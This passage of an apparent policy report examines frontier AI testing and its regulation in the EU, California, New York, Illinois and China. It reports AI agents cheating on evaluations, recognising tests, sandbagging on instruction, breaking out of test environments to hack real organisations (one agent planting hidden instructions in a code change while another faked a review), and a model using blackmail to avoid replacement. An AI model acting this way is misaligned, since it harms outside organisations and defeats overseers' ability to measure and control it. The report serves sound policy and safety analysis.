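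A model can also score well and still fail many times. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79 percent of one kind of attack, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, up from an earlier 96.23 percent. That is a big improvement, but at the new rate about 2,100 of every million similar attacks would still succeed.

### Models that recognise a test, or cheat

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, just as a driver slows down on seeing a police car. Tests often contain clues, such as a company with no real users or instructions that no customer would write. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

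UK AISI says the main limit of its supply-chain test is that Astra may have spotted signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The 29.2 percent figure could be too low if Astra behaved better because it suspected it was being observed, or too high if it attacked more freely because it had worked out that nobody real would be hurt. UK AISI says only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

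Testers look for this problem partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI looks for passages about how the model will be graded or monitored. Such passages are useful evidence, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, it could do so undetected.

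That shows an ability to sandbag when told to, which is different from doing it unprompted. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and outside testers disagreed about the newer model's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model noticed the tests and held back. But the disagreement could just as easily come from differences between the tests, and telling which explanation is right would take evidence from inside the model.

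Cheating, by contrast, usually raises a score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have done a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers can correct for much of this by reading the records of each run. In the United States, CAISI has built a tool that searches its old records for cheating.

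### Time, access and later improvements

Even a model that isn't concealing its abilities can be more capable than its test results suggest. UK AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, to work with on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. UK AISI later found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and how quickly the field seems to be advancing. An attacker with more money than the testers can run the model for longer.

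Attackers can also connect the model to better tools or guide it at difficult moments. UK AISI says either could improve the results on Zero Energy, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The company can also change the model without renaming it. One version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones 3 times in 10, and another solved it 6 times in 10. If a law requires a test only for each new model, it has to define when an update counts as a new model.

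A short testing period limits how much testers can do. By 2025 some of OpenAI's testers had less than a week, according to the Financial Times' sources. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester could finish only three such runs in a week, unless they had the computing power to do several at once. Zero Energy took UK AISI five months to build, so nobody could build a network like it during a 30-day review. Testers have to build their hardest tests before the model arrives, when they don't yet know what it can do.

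Testers also need access to both the finished product and a version with the filters off, like the one UK AISI had of Astra, because testing only one gives incomplete results.

### When the test itself does the damage

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. People who think testing at release is too late can cite this case, because the model had not yet been released.

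Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations, because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the open internet. In August UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own, which happened while it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It said that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), UK AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

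UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The blogger Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under those conditions. In one run, an agent hid instructions in a change it submitted to a software project, then had a second agent pretend to have reviewed the code.

These incidents show that dangerous behaviour can begin before release. But the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so moving the test earlier wouldn't have prevented it. Nobody knows how good a model is at hacking until someone tests it, so the developer has to contain the model during that first test to protect outsiders, for example by cutting off its internet access and having people watch the run and stop it if necessary. A law that required more testing without requiring containment could cause more incidents like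 these.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. After the breach, it put strict controls on training and evaluation. For Astra, it added a test of the model's behaviour, required before internal use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training its most capable models in the autumn only after cutting off their internet access. UK AISI also changed the security of its evaluations and ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

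Tests close to release are still useful for checking safeguards against misuse. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Most criminals can't get hold of a model until its developer releases it, and the safeguards against them may not be ready until shortly before then. But a rule against unauthorised actions by the model itself has to apply during development.

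The incidents also improved later tests. UK AISI's own incident included a supply-chain attack by Mythos 5, and the September test of Astra checked for the same kind of behaviour. UK AISI says that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing models, but that the problem of spotting new kinds of failure is still unsolved.

### Is the science too immature for a mandate?

Industry opponents of mandatory testing can use these findings to argue that tests don't yet measure danger reliably, and that a law would attach serious consequences to unreliable results. It could hold back a safe model or give the public false confidence in a dangerous one. It could also lock in today's methods just as researchers are replacing them. On this view, governments should leave testing voluntary until the science is more settled.

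Good evidence supports the first part. Models recognise tests and cheat on them, and two tests of Astra's behaviour gave opposite results. Testers also make ordinary mistakes. UK AISI set up Zero Energy's router wrongly, and OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release because of a setup error. Anthropic gave ambiguous test results as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

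Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a model is scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute that followed criticism from UK AISI. One study under discussion was an Anthropic experiment in which a model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Lynch, who worked on the experiment, described closing off the model's other options until blackmail was the best way to reach its goal, though he pointed out that the model could still have accepted replacement. Some researchers have defended their methods as rigorous and said that UK AISI's findings don't discredit every test of this kind. An experiment like this can show that a behaviour is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

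The claim that a law would freeze the methods is weaker. A law can require a developer to have its model tested for serious cyber abilities and let an agency choose and update the test. If lawmakers had written The Last Ones into a statute in April 2026, it would have been out of date by December, when models were solving a far harder network. If they had told an agency to use its hardest suitable test, the agency could have switched to Zero Energy without a new law. This depends on the agency having enough money and skilled staff to keep building new tests.

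Developers also rely on these tests. OpenAI used them to decide that Astra had reached its critical level for cybersecurity, and later to hold back GPT-6.1. It would be odd to call the results good enough for a company to hold back a product but too poor to show to a regulator. However, a company can use its judgement on ambiguous evidence, while a regulator that blocks a release needs a standard it can explain and apply to every developer. This difference matters much more for a power to block releases than for a duty to test and report.

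The evidence therefore supports a duty to run tests, contain the model while they run and report the results, since this doesn't require anyone to treat a pass as proof of safety. Governments can also reasonably impose consequences, such as stronger safeguards, for a confirmed dangerous ability if someone has read the records and ruled out cheating. The case is much weaker for certifying a model as safe, or for blocking a release because of a single score for how likely the model is to misbehave. Astra would have passed such a test more easily than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's simulation, but would have done much worse than Sol on UK AISI's.

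## Testing duties in force and how they are enforced

By December 2026 developers of frontier models faced binding rules in the European Union, California and China. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin a year later. Only China requires developers to get clearance before a public launch. The European Commission can take a model off the market after release. The American state laws require developers to disclose what they did, and Illinois also requires an outside audit, but none of the three lets officials block a release.

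### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A developer that passes the threshold must notify the European Commission (EU Reporter, 2025). The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that took less computing power to train. In its answers to common questions, it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

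Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and secure the model and the computers that hold it. An open licence doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

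Article 55 doesn't name specific tests or set a pass mark. Much of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

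Suppose Heron's developer has signed. It needs a written framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. In March it tests Heron for the four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also has to bring in outside evaluators, unless Heron is much like a model already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. When Heron breaks into the simulated network, the developer has to add safeguards until the risk is acceptable under its own framework, and it has promised not to release Heron before then. It then sends the AI Office a report on the tests and safeguards. The Office doesn't have to approve the report, so in practice the developer still decides whether to launch in May.

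The Commission gained enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, Article 93 lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* explains. Models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's Omnibus law of 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but not these powers.

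It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model still in the laboratory. Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has said more broadly that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Punto Informatico says the companies may challenge even the official's narrower reading in court.

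The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. It applies only to a "serious incident", which the Act defines by outcomes such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that gets into a website and reads private files may not cause any of these. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. It also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

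### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law covers such harm only if it arises in certain ways. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

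California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing or modifying a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Large developers also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risk from internal use. The law doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or which results are too dangerous. Heron's developer can therefore release it despite the simulated break-in if the developer's own framework allows it.

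Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the penalty rises with the severity of the offence. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty (McGuireWoods, 2025), so a hospital that loses its records to an attacker using Heron can't sue for it. Employees who report dangers can sue over retaliation.

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law lacks the verification. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, says the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic in the Carnegie Endowment's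 *Trust but Verify*. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but they also say California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The critics are right that the law doesn't require routine checks. The state receives documents and can investigate when it suspects a problem, but it doesn't have to examine any model or repeat any test.

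The law's weakness on incidents became obvious in the summer of 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law* (2025), most categories of incident require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside testing and makes a catastrophe significantly more likely.

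At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Under that reading, a law on catastrophic AI risk didn't require the developer to tell the state that about 700 of its AI agents had attacked another company for two and a half days. Snow's reading is plausible, because the breach happened during a test and nobody was hurt, but it means the law's definition leaves out the kind of near miss that a regulator would most want to hear about.

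The public learns even less than the state does. The bill, in Sidley's copy, exempts incident reports and reports on internal use from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined figures on incidents. By early October 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom had also signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

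### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois followed much the same plan. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the common duties as publishing a safety framework, issuing transparency reports and reporting critical incidents. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois copied them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In both states only the attorney general can enforce the law.

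Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. Under its Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It must keep the full audit for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

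The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and Illinois can fine a developer that didn't. But if the framework sets a very high threshold for danger, Heron can break into a network without putting the developer in violation of it, and the auditor can accurately report full compliance. The developer also hires the auditor, which may make the auditor lenient.

As in California, large developers in Illinois must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also notes that developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives.

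### China

China regulates public AI services under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so even a small company's chatbot can need clearance. The Measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, even when the model is far stronger than those chatbots.

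The provider carries out a security assessment, or pays someone else to, and files it with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves and send the filing back. The service can't lawfully launch until they accept the filing, so in practice the rule requires their approval.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes the assessment. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, mostly involving illegal content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. Assessors then sample at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5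 percent of a set that it should answer.

These tests suit their purpose, which is largely to control what a chatbot tells the public, but they provide little evidence about the dangers that the European and American rules address. Nobody has to test whether a model can break into a company's network, so a model could refuse every political question in the bank and still be able to do that. A 90 percent pass mark would also be far too low for requests about weapons, since a model that helped with one in ten would meet it.

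A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning and order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious.

The table gives the position for the largest developers.

| Rule | Who it covers | What is due before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
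|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated | Evaluation and risk reduction; for Code signatories, a report to the AI Office | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework and transparency report | Attorney general, on suspicion | $1 million per violation | No |
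| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published framework and transparency report | State regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | Frontier developers; audits above $500 million revenue | Published framework and transparency report | Yearly private auditor; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
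| China's Interim Measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration | Fines under other laws; suspension | Yes |

### Enforcement so far

In late August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent formal information requests to developers. This was its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Early reports said that more than 30 companies faced questions about safety, security and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two separate sets of requests. One covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring, and went to developers that the Commission hasn't named, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included makers of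 some of the most advanced models. The other went to the 30 or more companies and covered copyright and missing summaries of training data. If this account is right, most of the companies in the early reports weren't being asked about dangerous abilities.

A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. A request does not mean that anyone has been found to have broken the law. In October Virkkunen confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents involving their agents, with help from the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would make it less dependent on what developers choose to tell it.

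Both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before the public heard of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So a developer may share some things even without a clear duty to, though the RubyGems incident suggests that this depends a good deal on the developer.

In February 2026, within weeks of California's SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.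 The dispute shows that laws holding developers to their own promises are weaker when the promises are vague, because vague promises are harder to break.

The larger case rests on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month and sued on 16 November. He brought one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim is for a penalty under SB 53.

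According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar incidents, which supports his point, but that is a better reason to sue more companies than to sue none. No court has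 yet ruled on the claims.

Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies, which Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* describes as the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue agents. All of these actions rely on general powers that predate frontier models. If the court granted Florida's request, it would require outside oversight that the legislatures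 of California and New York have not required.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when:

**chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule**

For a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A $1 million fine would equal about 8 minutes' revenue.

Suppose this company builds Heron and is considering skipping 30 days of required testing. As in the earlier invented example, each day of delay costs it $2 million, so skipping the tests would save it $60 million. The last column shows how likely the company must be to get caught for the expected cost of a single maximum penalty to exceed that saving.

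| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it back | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 3 percent of turnover ($1.95 billion) | 11 days | About 3 percent |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation ($3 million) | 24 minutes | Never enough |
| California SB 53 ($1 million) | 8 minutes | Never enough |
| California Unfair Competition Law ($2,500) | About 1 second | Never enough |

The state penalties are per violation. At $1 million each, California would need to prove more than 60 violations to outweigh the $60 million even if it was certain to catch the company, and more than 600 if the chance of catching it was 10 percent. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents in the California complaint was one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, at $2,500 per violation. But California courts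 have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled. A million misled users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant, more than the European fine.

The European figure of 3 percent is also a maximum, and actual fines can be much lower. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of 10 percent of annual revenue. The fine was less than half a percent of its parent company's annual revenue. If the Commission fined Heron's developer a tenth of the maximum, the chance of being caught would have to be about 31 percent to deter it. If delay cost the company roughly $18 million a day, a tenth of its daily revenue, skipping the tests would save it about $530 million. Even the full 3 percent fine would then deter it only if the chance of being caught were at least 27 percent.

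All of this assumes that obeying the rule means delaying a release. SB 53 doesn't require a delay, so obeying it usually involves little more than some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment. A $1 million penalty may be plenty to make a company publish a routine report on time. The penalty is weakest when a test has gone badly and the company could lose a major customer by publishing the result, which is when the public most needs the report.

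The chance of being caught is hard to estimate, but the California complaint offers some evidence. If its figures are right, OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it admitted to the attorney general. According to NPR, it also admitted to more incidents than outside researchers had found. So outsiders would probably have missed many of them without the state's investigation. Protection for employees who report problems raises the chance of detection, as will the Illinois audits and the Commission's own test facilities. Bonta's office is also building up its in-house AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. But better detection wouldn't deter a violation that gains a company $60 million and carries a $1 million penalty, because the company would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

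### Sanctions other than fines

Losing a market can cost far more than a fine. Suppose Heron's developer earns a fifth of its $65 billion in the European Union. Being shut out would cost it nearly $36 million a day, so after about 55 days it would have lost more than the maximum fine. The Commission can restrict a single model and leave the company's older ones on sale, which would cost the company less and be easier to justify. But the Commission may hesitate to order a withdrawal once European businesses depend on the model, and it can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

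Court orders can change how a company operates. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that ignores a court order risks contempt of court, with penalties that can grow until it obeys. An order to hand over profits would also take away more of the gain from breaking the rule than a small fixed fine does. Lawsuits are slow, though, and a model released in May could be obsolete before a judge rules on it.

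Bad publicity can work much faster than legal enforcement. OpenAI paused some of its work, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, before any regulator had fined it. Competitors, customers and governments were watching, and the company may also have been alarmed by what its own agents had done.

But publicity works only if someone discovers the incident. Hugging Face spotted and stopped the break-in without help, and OpenAI took several more days to realise that its own tests were the source, according to KQED. A smaller victim might never have noticed. Incident reports could make up for that, but California keeps them confidential and didn't require one for this breach.

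## The arguments from delay, cost and competition with China

Complying with a testing rule can cost a developer more than the fine for breaking it, and opponents of mandatory testing base their practical case on that cost. In May 2026 President Trump put off signing an executive order under which developers could have submitted their most advanced models to national-security agencies up to 90 days before release. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Trump had received calls objecting to the order from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, Elon Musk of xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Testing under the order would have been voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it. But Sacks reportedly feared that it would become a licensing system in practice and slow releases,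 and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters "we're leading China" and said he didn't want to get in the way of that.

### How much a review delays a release

While a model waits a month for reviewers, customers can't use it and its developer earns nothing from it. The lost benefits can be large. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic's Mythos model. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them.

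Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find and fix flaws before the public could get it, so delaying only the public release wouldn't have stopped that work. But under the federal order that Trump signed in June, the government's 30 days to review a model come before the developer's trusted partners get it. A review that used all 30 days could therefore delay the partners' defensive work too.

Developers also worry about sales, because the best model is usually overtaken quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Its top spot changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 30-day wait is about 60 percent of that time, and a 90-day wait is nearly twice as long.

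A model loses less of its lead to a testing delay if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose a model called Heron is ready to launch on 1 May, and a rival's better model is ready seven weeks later.

| Who waits | Heron launches | Rival launches | Heron's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 May | 19 June | 49 days |
| Both, for 30 days | 31 May | 19 July | 49 days |
| Heron only, for 30 days | 31 May | 19 June | 19 days |
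| Heron only, for 90 days | 30 July | 19 June | None |

Heron keeps its full seven weeks if the rule binds both companies, and loses them only if its rival can skip the review. So the argument about sales is stronger against a voluntary scheme, where a careful company waits and its competitor doesn't, than against a binding one. Under a binding scheme both companies would still start earning a month later, but they could go on selling their models after better ones come out.

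The table also assumes that the review starts when Heron is ready to sell, but it can start much earlier. Heron's developer finished training on 1 March and spends most of the next two months on safeguards. If the government tests Heron in April, the launch isn't delayed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months before release, which leaves enough time for a 30-day review. A company that gives its testers less than a week, as the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI sometimes did in 2025, would have to wait three weeks longer. The rule would cause the longest delays for the companies that test the least, and supporters would probably say that is its purpose.

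A review that runs alongside the developer's own work can still cause delay. The developer may finish the safeguards late, and reviewers need to test those too. Reviewers may find a problem that takes weeks to fix, or the agency may not have enough staff to start on time. Seventeen models set a new record in about 28 months, or roughly seven a year, so one team could review each for 30 days and be busy for about seven months of the year. The team would soon fall behind if the rule also covered every update and every model just below the record.

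For most customers, a month's delay means a month with a slightly weaker model. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, a month's delay deprives customers of about two points of improvement. They would lose far more if the delayed model were a sudden jump like Mythos, but such models also most need testing.

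### The lead over China

Sacks argues that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes the remark and explains the fear behind it, that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful technology in history if America slowed down and China didn't. Some people who want slower development accept part of this argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China.

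To measure the lead, researchers ask how long ago American models could do what the best Chinese models do now. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking, finds that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

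The next table shows how much of each gap a review would use up if it delayed every American model for the full review period and didn't delay Chinese models.

| Comparison | Gap | Share used by 30 days | Share used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models, Epoch's average since 2023 | 7 months | 14% | 42% |
| US and Chinese models, Epoch's smallest gap | 4 months | 25% | 74% |
| US models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | About 8 months | 12% | 37% |
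| Closed and open-weight models, Epoch | 4 months | 25% | 74% |
| Closed and open-weight models on hacking, UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | 14% to 25% | 42% to 74% |

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, a 30-day review leaves at least three-quarters of the lead. A 90-day review could take most of it.

The American lead can look much smaller on other tests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 notes that Fable 5 had come out only 37 days earlier, though he doesn't think such results settle whether Chinese models have caught up. On that kind of work, a 30-day wait would have used up most of the lead.

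K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about half of the tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months before K3, had averaged 16. The American lead may therefore be about five months in the abilities that security tests measure, compared with a few weeks in building websites.

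### Do the delays add up?

Testing a model at release delays its sale, but the developer can keep building the next one. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and reviewers hold each one for 30 days while the company trains the next. The delays don't accumulate, so the fourth release is 30 days late, just like the first.

The delays add up if work on each model has to wait for the review of the last. Each model would then take four months instead of three, so the company would finish three a year instead of four. It would lose about three months a year, which would erase a four-month lead in 16 months and a seven-month lead in 28. Some waiting is likely, because developers learn from how customers use a model and pay for new training partly out of its revenue, and engineers who are answering reviewers' questions aren't building anything new. The risk is greatest under a rule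 that covers internal use, such as the SAFE AI Act, because a model that writes software well can help build its successor.

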